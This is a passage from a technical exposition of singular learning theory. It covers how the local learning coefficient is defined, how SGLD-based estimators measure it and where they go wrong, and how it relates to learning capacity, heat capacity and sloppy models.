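Here $c$ is a positive constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is always rational, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Applying the same definition to the whole parameter space gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

A small $\lambda$ means high degeneracy, because the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance $\epsilon$ decreases. When $m = 1$, halving a small $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to say where the acceptable parameters lie. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes shrink as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its volume shrinks as $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$.

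The three losses from the background section are simple enough to measure directly:

- For $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$, the region is an ellipse of area $1000\pi\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ is below $10^{-6}$. So $\lambda = 1$, exactly as for $a^2 + b^2$. The tiny coefficient affects only the constant $c$.
- For $a^2 + b^4$, the region extends about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the $a$ direction and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ in the $b$ direction. The area shrinks as $\epsilon^{3/4}$, so $\lambda = 3/4$.
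- For $a^2b^2$, the region is a star with four arms along the axes. Its area is $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Near any other point on an axis, the region is a plain strip, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

Unlike an eigenvalue spectrum, the learning coefficient does not depend on the choice of parameters. Lau and colleagues show that a smooth invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can change $c$ but not $\lambda$ or $m$.

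Rescaling $b$ turns $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ into $a^2 + b^2$, so any quantity that is invariant under smooth changes of variables, including $\lambda$, has the same value for both. A nearly flat direction therefore adds as much to $\lambda$ as a steep one, and only exact flatness lowers $\lambda$.

### Resolving a singularity

For most losses the low-loss region is too complicated to measure directly. Watanabe's method relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, called resolution of singularities. It applies to any loss that has a convergent power series. The theorem says that new coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ exist, perhaps in several overlapping patches, in which the loss above its minimum is just a product of powers:

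$$K = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad dw = b(u)\,\big|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}\big|\,du,$$

with $b(u)$ positive. The powers $h_j$ record how strongly the new coordinates squeeze volume near the minimum.

With a single coordinate, the volume is easy to compute. The condition $u^{2k} < \epsilon$ means $|u| < \epsilon^{1/2k}$, and integrating $|u|^h$ over that range gives a multiple of $\epsilon^{(h+1)/2k}$. With several coordinates and patches, the part that shrinks most slowly dominates the total, so

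$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j},$$

where the minimum runs over all coordinates in all patches. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for this minimum. The loss $a^2b^2$ is already a product. Both coordinates have $k = 1$ and $h = 0$, so they tie at $1/2$, which gives $m = 2$.

The loss $a^2 + b^4$ is a sum, so it needs new coordinates. Setting $b = u$ and $a = u^2v$ gives

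$$a^2 + b^4 = u^4(1 + v^2), \qquad da\,db = u^2\,du\,dv.$$

With $v$ between −1 and 1, the factor $1 + v^2$ stays between 1 and 2, so it does not affect the exponent. The ratio for $u$ is $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$, as before. This patch covers the points where $|a| \le b^2$. The substitution $a = \pm s^2$, $b = st$ covers the others and gives the same ratio. The new coordinates replace the origin with a line that has one point for each parabola $a = vb^2$.

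Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them is usually impractical. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that finds $\lambda$ for any two-parameter polynomial loss with rational coefficients. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, presents exact formulas for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. The paper also extends the analysis to some ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with smooth activation functions.

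### Between the Hessian's rank and the parameter count

*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, points out that the Hessian's rank can be a poor count of effective dimensions. For example, the Hessian of the loss $a^2b^2$ has rank zero at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, although the loss changes nearby.

The rank of the Hessian still gives a lower bound. If the rank is $r$, one can choose smooth coordinates near the minimum in which

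$$L(w) - L(w^*) = u_1^2 + \dots + u_r^2 + g(v_1, \dots, v_{d-r}),$$

where $g$ has no quadratic terms. Contributions from separate variables add up, so $\lambda$ is $r/2$ plus the learning coefficient of $g$, which cannot be negative.

The same formula gives an upper bound. The lowest-order terms of $g$ must be at least quartic, because cubic terms would make the loss fall below its minimum on one side. Near the minimum, $g$ is therefore at most a constant times the fourth power of the distance, and its low-loss region contains a ball of radius proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. This means that the learning coefficient of $g$ is at most $(d-r)/4$. Altogether,

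$$\frac{r}{2} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{d+r}{4} \;\le\; \frac{d}{2}.$$

The excess of $\lambda$ over $r/2$ comes entirely from how the loss grows in directions of zero curvature. A direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing. A separate direction in which it grows as the fourth power of distance adds $1/4$, and one in which it grows as the sixth power adds $1/6$.

| Loss and minimum | Half the Hessian's rank | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Half the number of parameters |
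|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ at the origin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2 + b^4$ at the origin | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ at (0.5, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ at the origin | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

In larger models the bounds can be far apart. Consider a linear network with two weight matrices, each 100 by 100, whose correct output is always zero. It has 20,000 parameters, and its Hessian is zero where all the weights are zero. At that point, the bounds only place $\lambda$ between 0 and 5,000, while Aoyagi's formula gives 3,750. For matrices of size 1 by 1, where the network's output is $abx$, the same formula gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, matching the values computed above for $a^2b^2$.

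### Free energy and sudden changes of solution

The volume law leads to the free energy by a short argument. With $n$ samples, the data can hardly detect an excess loss below $1/n$, so the posterior near $w^*$ fills a volume of roughly $V(1/n)$. Minus the logarithm of that volume is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. Adding the fit to the data gives Watanabe's expansion,

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

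where $O_p(1)$ stands for random terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. For a regular model this reduces to the Bayesian information criterion. The multiplicity can matter at realistic sample sizes. For $a^2b^2$ at the origin with a million samples, $\lambda\log n$ is about 6.9, and the $\log\log n$ term lowers it to 4.3.

The expansion requires $w^*$ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good minimum nearby. It also requires the excess log-loss on individual examples not to vary too much compared with its average. Lau and colleagues note that this second condition always holds if the model can match the true distribution exactly, but that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

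Suppose that two regions of parameter space, A and B, offer different solutions. A has the higher loss but the lower learning coefficient. Ignoring the smaller terms, we have

$$F_A - F_B \approx n\,(L_A - L_B) - (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

With few samples the logarithmic term dominates and most of the posterior lies in A, but as samples accumulate the linear term becomes larger and the posterior moves to B. If $\lambda_A = 10$, $\lambda_B = 50$ and the losses differ by 0.01, the two free energies are equal at about 42,600 samples. Near that point, every thousand extra samples shifts the log-odds by about 9 on average, which is nearly enough to take A's share of the posterior from 99% to 1%. The change is therefore sudden relative to the size of the dataset, and researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

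The exact location is uncertain because the bounded terms and random fluctuations in the data both shift it. Despite this uncertainty, more data favour solutions with lower loss, even if they are less degenerate. When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower $\lambda$. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection, following Watanabe.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

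These results concern a posterior, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through parameter space, usually with a fixed dataset and a growing number of training steps. The posterior can shift between distant regions regardless of what lies between them, but gradient descent has to travel from one to the other. Applying the phase-transition argument to training therefore assumes that gradient descent trades loss against $\lambda$ roughly as the posterior does. Lau and colleagues suspect that $\lambda$ also affects which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, but they say that this effect is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning.

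Watanabe showed that the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $n$ is the number of training examples. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, say it is unknown whether this link to generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting.

Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates of the LLC and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. This fits the idea that stochastic gradient descent favours degenerate solutions. But these settings change training in many other ways, and nobody knows the true LLC of such a network.

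Even if gradient descent does favour low $\lambda$, that would not explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. Skalse, a critic of the theory, pointed out that such an explanation would be circular, and Lau and colleagues agree. They give the example of a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function, at $w = 1$, has $\lambda = 1/2$. The lookup table, at $w = 0$, has $\lambda = 1/16$, so the posterior prefers it. A low $\lambda$ means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent. To explain simple behaviour, one would also have to show that real architectures make simple functions easy to represent. Lau and colleagues think this plausible, because a network's weights act more like a program than like a dial between two ready-made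 functions.

### Estimating the coefficient near a checkpoint

For large nonlinear networks, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling. The procedure of Lau and colleagues starts from a checkpoint $w^*$, a saved setting of the network's parameters, and records its training loss $L_n(w^*)$. It then defines a probability distribution around the checkpoint,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big\}.$$

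The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. A value below 1 flattens the posterior and lets the samples spread into regions of higher loss. The term with $\gamma$ replaces the ball in the definition and keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

To draw samples, the procedure uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary mini-batch training with added noise. Each step is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi,$$

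where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch of examples and $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the parameters towards lower loss, while the noise pushes them around. After discarding an initial stretch, during which the loss is still rising to its typical level, one averages the loss along the rest of the chain. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

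Under the volume law, the volume with excess loss below $K$ grows as $K^\lambda$, so the volume at excess loss close to $K$ is proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$. Sampling weights this by $e^{-n\beta K}$. The average of $K$ under the resulting distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

Watanabe proved that with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$, an estimator of this kind has no bias in the limit of large $n$. His theorem assumes exact sampling from a bounded region. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that a Gaussian tether gives the same answer for suitable $\gamma$. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better. The estimate then depends on the resolution $n\beta$.

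### Tests where the answer is known

The main test uses deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formulas give the true value. Lau and colleagues generated 54 to 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and tuned the sampler separately for each size. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, both at the true parameters and at parameters found by training. On a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two samplers agreed almost exactly on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

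These tests are easier than the intended use in at least two ways. The formula gives the global coefficient, the lowest LLC of any global minimum, while the estimate is for whichever minimum the researchers picked. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but couldn't be certain. The training targets also had no noise, so every example has zero loss and zero gradient at the true parameters. Unlike with a language model, there is then hardly any mini-batch noise near the checkpoint, and the chain can't reach a lower loss than it started from.

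Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed the mismatch between global and local values by constructing minima of deep linear networks whose LLC they could calculate exactly. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million parameters, its average at these degenerate minima could be correct, but only at step sizes where many runs broke down numerically. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked networks in the correct order more often, which is what matters when only comparing checkpoints. However, it overestimated the LLC at typical minima.

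Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues provide a harder test, using nonlinear networks with only two parameters. Each network applies the same small weight matrix several times, raising the results to a fixed power between layers. When that power was two, SGLD gave the following estimates at the point where both parameters are zero.

| Layers | Exact $\lambda$ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
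| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

All the estimates came from the same sampler settings, so better tuning might have reduced the errors. The chains were probably too short. In 10,000 steps of size $10^{-5}$, the noise moves a parameter by only about 0.3. With five layers, the loss grows as at least the 62nd power of the distance from the origin, so a chain has to move far before the loss changes noticeably. The estimates are in the correct order, but they are a poor guide to how much one network differs from another. The exact values for one and five layers differ by a factor of 31, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

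### Step size, tether and gradient noise

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out fully in the available time, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that on a small language model, plain SGLD can produce plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning, whereas the RMSProp version's failures are easy to notice.

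The effect of the tether is easy to calculate when the loss is quadratic. A direction with curvature $\mu$ should add $1/2$ to the estimate, but with the tether it adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

For the loss $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ with a million samples, $\beta = 1/\log n$ and $\gamma = 1$, the $b$ direction adds only 0.06 to the estimate. The total is 0.56, although $\lambda$ is 1. Weakening the tether by lowering $\gamma$ would bring the estimate closer to $\lambda$, but it would also let the chain drift away from the minimum.

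This affects how to interpret estimates for real networks. Lau and colleagues report estimates of around 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. If the true $\lambda$ were 1,000, the lower bound above would limit the Hessian's rank to 2,000. But they used 60,000 examples and $\gamma = 100$, so any direction with curvature below about 0.02 would add less than half of its full contribution to the estimate. Many nearly flat directions could therefore be missing from the total.

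Mini-batches also bias the estimate. Each step uses the gradient on a random batch, and the error in that gradient adds to the noise that SGLD injects deliberately. If a parameter's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, and each batch has $M$ examples, the variance of the extra noise is $\eta(n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4M$ times that of the deliberate noise. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for networks of a million parameters, this ratio is about $0.13\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ were 1, the total noise variance would be about 13% too high, and the estimate would be too high by a similar proportion.

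Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, propose a sampler that is less sensitive to this noise. At every step, each parameter moves up or down by the same fixed amount, and the gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so an unusually large gradient error can't move the chain far. They prove that the part of the error bound due to mini-batches is never larger than for SGLD. In their regression and classification experiments, the sampler stayed stable where SGLD failed, but they did not test it for estimating $\lambda$.

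No theory yet predicts how large the remaining errors are. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the bias due to the step size as an open problem. The usual proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this is false for linear networks with more than one layer. They regard SGLD's success near individual minima as an unexplained empirical fact.

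### Checkpoints that are not minima

$\lambda$ is positive by definition, but estimates are sometimes negative because the chain finds parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) takes a negative estimate to mean that the checkpoint was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues point out that the estimate can also be negative at a genuine local minimum if the chain moves into a deeper basin nearby. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger tether, each of which can distort the estimate in other ways.

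Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely minima, and there the definition of the LLC does not apply. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what the estimator gives on a plain slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature at all. In the notation used here, the result is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With the sample size and tether used in the digit-recognition experiment, a gradient of length 0.1 would give an estimate of about −3,000. In a real network, curvature limits this effect because the chain soon reaches the bottom of the slope. But a positive estimate partway through training may still be the sum of a positive contribution from the local geometry and a negative one from the slope.

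Imai's 2019 estimator uses the variance of the sampled loss instead of its average. The distribution of $K$ that gives an average of $\lambda/(n\beta)$ has a variance of $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so multiplying the variance by $(n\beta)^2$ also recovers $\lambda$. The estimate needs no baseline loss and cannot be negative. However, Cai found that measuring each loss on a mini-batch inflates the variance. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this measurement noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one checkpoint. Cai's method measures the loss several times at each sampled point, estimates the noise variance from the spread of those measurements, and subtracts it.

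The correction fixes neither the bias that noisy gradients cause in the sampler itself nor the problem of slopes. On the plain slope above, the variance estimator gives the same number with the opposite sign, so a steep checkpoint appears to have a large learning coefficient. Cai therefore treats any value from the middle of training as a measurement that depends on the chosen tether and temperature, and reserves the symbol $\lambda$ for the low-temperature limit at a true minimum.

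## The finite-data view: how many parameters a given dataset can pin down

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes the limit of infinite data, where a nearly flat direction counts as much as a steep one. Real datasets are finite and leave many nearly flat directions undetermined. A third view connects the two theories at finite data through the number of parameter combinations that a given dataset can determine. In physics, this number corresponds to heat capacity, the energy that a material absorbs per degree of warming.

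LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, worked out the statistical version of heat capacity, found its limit for singular models and applied it to a sloppy model. Vaintrob's later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, deals only with singular learning theory. He argues that the theory's experiments measure thermodynamic quantities rather than properties of singularities, and would like researchers to use physical terms such as free energy and heat capacity for these quantities.

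### Sample size as inverse temperature

A physical system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. It visits states of almost any energy when hot and stays near the lowest when cold. The Bayesian posterior has the same form, since it weights each parameter setting by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times the prior. LaMont and Wiggins therefore match parameter settings with states, the loss with energy, the prior with the number of states available, and the sample size $n$ with $1/T$. A small dataset corresponds to a hot system because it leaves many parameter settings plausible.

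Physicists obtain energy and heat capacity by differentiating the free energy. With $F_n = -\log Z_n$ as before, the statistical versions are

$$U(n) = \frac{\partial F_n}{\partial n}, \qquad C(n) = -n^2\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial n}.$$

Since $n$ is a whole number, $U$ is the difference $F_n - F_{n-1}$. This is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to one example after learning from the others, so $U$ is the prediction loss that leave-one-out cross-validation estimates. $C$ measures how quickly predictions improve as data arrive, and LaMont and Wiggins call it the learning capacity.

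In Watanabe's expansion, the free energy averaged over datasets is about $nL_0 + \lambda\log n$, where $L_0$ is the lowest possible loss. Differentiating once gives $U \approx L_0 + \lambda/n$, and differentiating again gives $C \approx \lambda$. The learning capacity therefore tends to $d/2$ in a regular model with $d$ parameters and to the learning coefficient in a singular one.

The regular case has a counterpart in physics, the equipartition theorem, under which each degree of freedom with quadratic energy has an average thermal energy of $T/2$. Similarly, each parameter of a regular model fitted to $n$ examples adds $1/(2n)$ to the prediction loss, regardless of the parameter's role. With 50 parameters and 1,000 examples, the total added loss is 0.025 per prediction.

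### Parameters that freeze out

Equipartition fails in many real materials because some degrees of freedom "freeze out", meaning they stop contributing to the heat capacity at certain temperatures. LaMont and Wiggins found the same behaviour in simple statistical models.

Their first example is a normal distribution in $K$ dimensions with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean, for which the prior is a Gaussian of variance $\sigma_0^2$. The learning capacity is

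$$C = \frac{K}{2\,(1 + N_0/n)^2}, \qquad N_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

$N_0$ is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. When $n$ is far below $N_0$, the prior largely determines the estimate of the mean and new data hardly improve the predictions, so $C$ is close to zero. The capacity is $K/8$ at $n = N_0$ and about $0.41K$ at $n = 10N_0$, most of the way to $K/2$.

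Parameters can also freeze out when the dataset is large. If each coordinate of the mean must be a whole number, enough data will identify the correct value. There is then nothing left to learn, so the capacity falls to zero. With a variance of 15, this starts to happen once $n$ is well above 15, because the standard error is then smaller than the spacing between whole numbers.

The sloppy example is a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The model has three parameters, the two decay rates and the proportion of each species, and the data are 100 observed lifetimes. When the species are equally common and one decays ten times as fast as the other, the learning capacity is 1.5, half the parameter count. When only the slower species is present, the other's decay rate has no effect on the data, and the capacity falls to 0.61. LaMont and Wiggins interpret this as roughly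 one effective parameter. Because 0.61 is the capacity at 100 observations, it need not equal $\lambda$.

They also object to defining sloppiness by a logarithmically spaced spectrum, because the spectrum depends on the choice of parameters. A normal model whose coordinates have widely different variances has such a spectrum, yet with enough data it predicts like any other regular model. They propose calling a model "predictively sloppy" when its learning capacity is below half its parameter count. By this definition, a model can be sloppy with a thousand examples but not with a billion.

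The mechanism fits the hyper-ribbon picture. Where the model manifold is narrower than the statistical error, its edges constrain the parameter more tightly than the data do. In the earlier loss $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$, with $b$ between −1 and 1, the $b$ direction adds almost nothing to the learning capacity at 10,000 samples but nearly its full $1/2$ at 100 million.

### What the LLC estimator measures on a quadratic loss

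For a quadratic loss, we can work out exactly what the estimator of Lau and colleagues gives at tether strength $\gamma$ and resolution $n\beta$. The previous section stated the contribution of a single direction, and the full formula follows from the sampling distribution. Let $h_1, \dots, h_d$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian and $u_i$ the displacement along the $i$th eigenvector, so that the excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i u_i^2$. The sampling distribution is then proportional to

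$$\exp\Big\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (n\beta h_i + \gamma)\,u_i^2\Big\}.$$

Each $u_i$ is an independent Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta h_i + \gamma)$. Substituting these variances into the excess loss and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

A direction whose eigenvalue is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds $1/2$ to $\hat\lambda$, one far below it adds almost nothing, and one at the threshold adds $1/4$. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the eigenvalues above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. As the resolution increases, the threshold moves down through the spectrum, and $\hat\lambda$ rises by $1/2$ for each eigenvalue the threshold passes. Each rise is gradual, with a direction's contribution growing from 9% to 91% of its full value over a hundredfold increase in resolution.

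For a quadratic loss, the estimate depends only on the ratio $n\beta/\gamma$. Making the tether $\gamma$ 100 times weaker has the same effect as making the resolution $n\beta$ 100 times higher, so two estimates for the same network can differ just because researchers chose different tethers.

The sum without the factor of one half is an established measure of model complexity. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) applies it to the Hessian of neural networks, calls it effective dimensionality, and interprets it as the number of parameters that the data have determined. Eigenvalues near zero don't imply that the loss is constant in many directions, although the paper says they do. For example, the losses $a^2 + 10^{-6}b^2$ and $a^2 + b^4$ each have a Hessian eigenvalue at or near zero at the origin, but both vary with $b$.

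Learning capacity and $\hat\lambda$ are closely related for any loss, quadratic or not. Write $s = n\beta$. By the definition of the estimator, the average excess loss is $\hat\lambda/s$. If this takes the place of $U$, and $s$ takes the place of sample size, we get

$$C = -s^2\frac{d}{ds}\left(\frac{\hat\lambda}{s}\right) = \hat\lambda - \frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log s}.$$

So the learning capacity $C$ is $\hat\lambda$ minus the slope of $\hat\lambda$ in $\log(n\beta)$, and it equals $\hat\lambda$ wherever $\hat\lambda$ has levelled off. Vaintrob calls $\hat\lambda$ a heat capacity, which is strictly correct only there. For the quadratic loss, $C$ is half the sum of the squares of the fractions above. This is the formula of LaMont and Wiggins, with $\gamma/h_i$ as the critical sample size $N_0$ of each direction.

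Heat capacity is also proportional to the variance of the energy, a standard result in physics. Here $C$ equals $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the sampled loss, which is Imai's variance estimator from the previous section. The average-based and variance-based estimators should therefore disagree away from a plateau, even with perfect sampling.

### Two losses that give the same reading

A simple calculation shows that a single estimate of the learning coefficient can hide large differences between losses. Suppose two losses have twelve parameters each, and both are sampled perfectly with a tether of $\gamma = 1$. The first is quadratic, with a sloppy spectrum of eigenvalues $1, 0.1, 0.01, \ldots, 10^{-11}$. The second has four quadratic directions with curvature 1, one direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance, and seven in which it is constant. The first loss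 is regular, so its true learning coefficient is $\lambda = 6$, while the second has $\lambda = 4 \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = 2.25$.

| Resolution $n\beta$ | Sloppy loss: $\hat\lambda$ | Sloppy loss: $C$ | Loss with flat directions: $\hat\lambda$ | Loss with flat directions: $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 1.25 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 2.20 |
| $10^4$ | 2.25 | 2.03 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $10^6$ | 3.25 | 3.03 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
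| $10^8$ | 4.25 | 4.03 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $10^{12}$ | 5.95 | 5.90 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

At a resolution of $10^4$, or about 117,000 examples with the usual choice $\beta = 1/\log n$, both estimates are 2.25, so they can't distinguish the two losses. At $10^6$, or about 17 million examples, the sloppy loss gives 3.25 and the other still gives 2.25. Scanning over resolution can therefore separate the losses even when a single estimate can't. The sloppy estimate comes close to its true value of 6 only at around $10^{12}$, or some 30 trillion examples.

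The variance also distinguishes the two losses. At $10^4$ the learning capacity is 2.03 for the sloppy loss and 2.25 for the other, because only the sloppy estimate is still rising. In principle, one chain at one resolution is therefore enough to find the estimate's slope as well as its value. But the difference is small compared with sampling error, and seeing it clearly would take well over a thousand independent samples even in this toy example.

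A plateau in such a scan rules out eigenvalues only in the range that the threshold has crossed, so it does not prove that any direction is exactly flat. If the seven flat directions had curvatures of $10^{-9}$ instead of zero, $\hat\lambda$ at $10^6$ would change by less than 0.004. The value 2.25 is more informative, since a quadratic loss can produce a long plateau only at a multiple of $1/2$. But in a network whose estimate is in the thousands, a difference of a quarter would be too small to measure.

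A steady rise in $\hat\lambda$ also does not prove that the loss is quadratic. In *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob reports that $\hat\lambda$ grew roughly as the square of $\log n$ in a small network whose Hessian is zero at the point in question.

### The penalty accumulates over all scales

Two regions with the same $\hat\lambda$ at one resolution can have very different free energies. The free energy minus the best fit's loss term has slope $\hat\lambda$ in $\log(n\beta)$, so the total complexity penalty is the area under the whole $\hat\lambda$ curve up to the current resolution.

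With an ordinary posterior ($\beta = 1$), the tether as the prior and 10,000 samples, the penalty in the example is about 12.0 for the sloppy loss and 21.0 for the loss with flat directions. If both regions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the sloppy one by nearly 9,000 to 1, even though its true $\lambda$ is much higher. The penalties become equal at about 100 million samples, and the posterior favours the region with the lower $\lambda$ only beyond that point. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the penalty for either model would be about 55 at 10,000 samples.

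Some other definitions of effective dimension resemble this running total more than $\hat\lambda$. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) uses the FIM to measure distance and counts how many boxes of side $1/\sqrt{n}$ it takes to cover the whole model. A direction along which the model is shorter than a box hardly affects the count. The logarithm of the count builds up over every scale larger than the box, so the resulting dimension is a kind of average over those scales, while $\hat\lambda$ describes only the current scale. *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024) divides parameter space into medium-sized pieces, then covers each piece with smaller balls so the covering can adapt to local geometry.

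### Retraining networks at many sample sizes

The most direct way to measure learning capacity is to train on different amounts of data and see how the test loss falls. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, did this for several kinds of network that were standard at the time. At each of about 15 sample sizes, they drew four random datasets, split each into five folds for cross-validation, and trained five networks from different starting points on every split, for a total of 100 networks per sample size.

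They assumed that $C$ follows an S-shaped curve in $\log n$, derived the test loss this implies, and fitted it to the measurements. They did this instead of computing $C$ from neighbouring points because differentiating a noisy curve magnifies the noise. Their results at the largest sample size were as follows.

| Network | Task | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
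| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN | Small photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | Small photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | Wikipedia text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM | Wikipedia text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

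Learning capacity is half the effective number of parameters, so even by the highest estimate, the data seems to have determined fewer than 4% of the possible combinations of weights. But the errors are large, and for the two networks trained on digits they are nearly as large as the estimates.

Chen and colleagues propose using the measure to choose between architectures, arguing that lower capacity goes with lower test loss. The evidence for this is weak. Comparing architectures at the same sample size, they found a Kendall rank correlation between capacity and test loss of 0.40 for digits, 0.22 for photographs and −0.03 for text, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

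They had more success with double descent, a pattern in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. When they plotted the test loss of fully connected networks against learning capacity instead of the number of weights, the pattern disappeared. The loss rose with capacity at sample sizes up to 10,000 and showed no significant trend at 50,000.

They also compared learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to $1/n$, a count that comes from a theoretical bound on the test loss. This count is a version of the sum in the quadratic formula with a sharp cutoff. Its rank correlation with learning capacity was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2 for LeNet. The high correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both quantities tend to rise with sample size.

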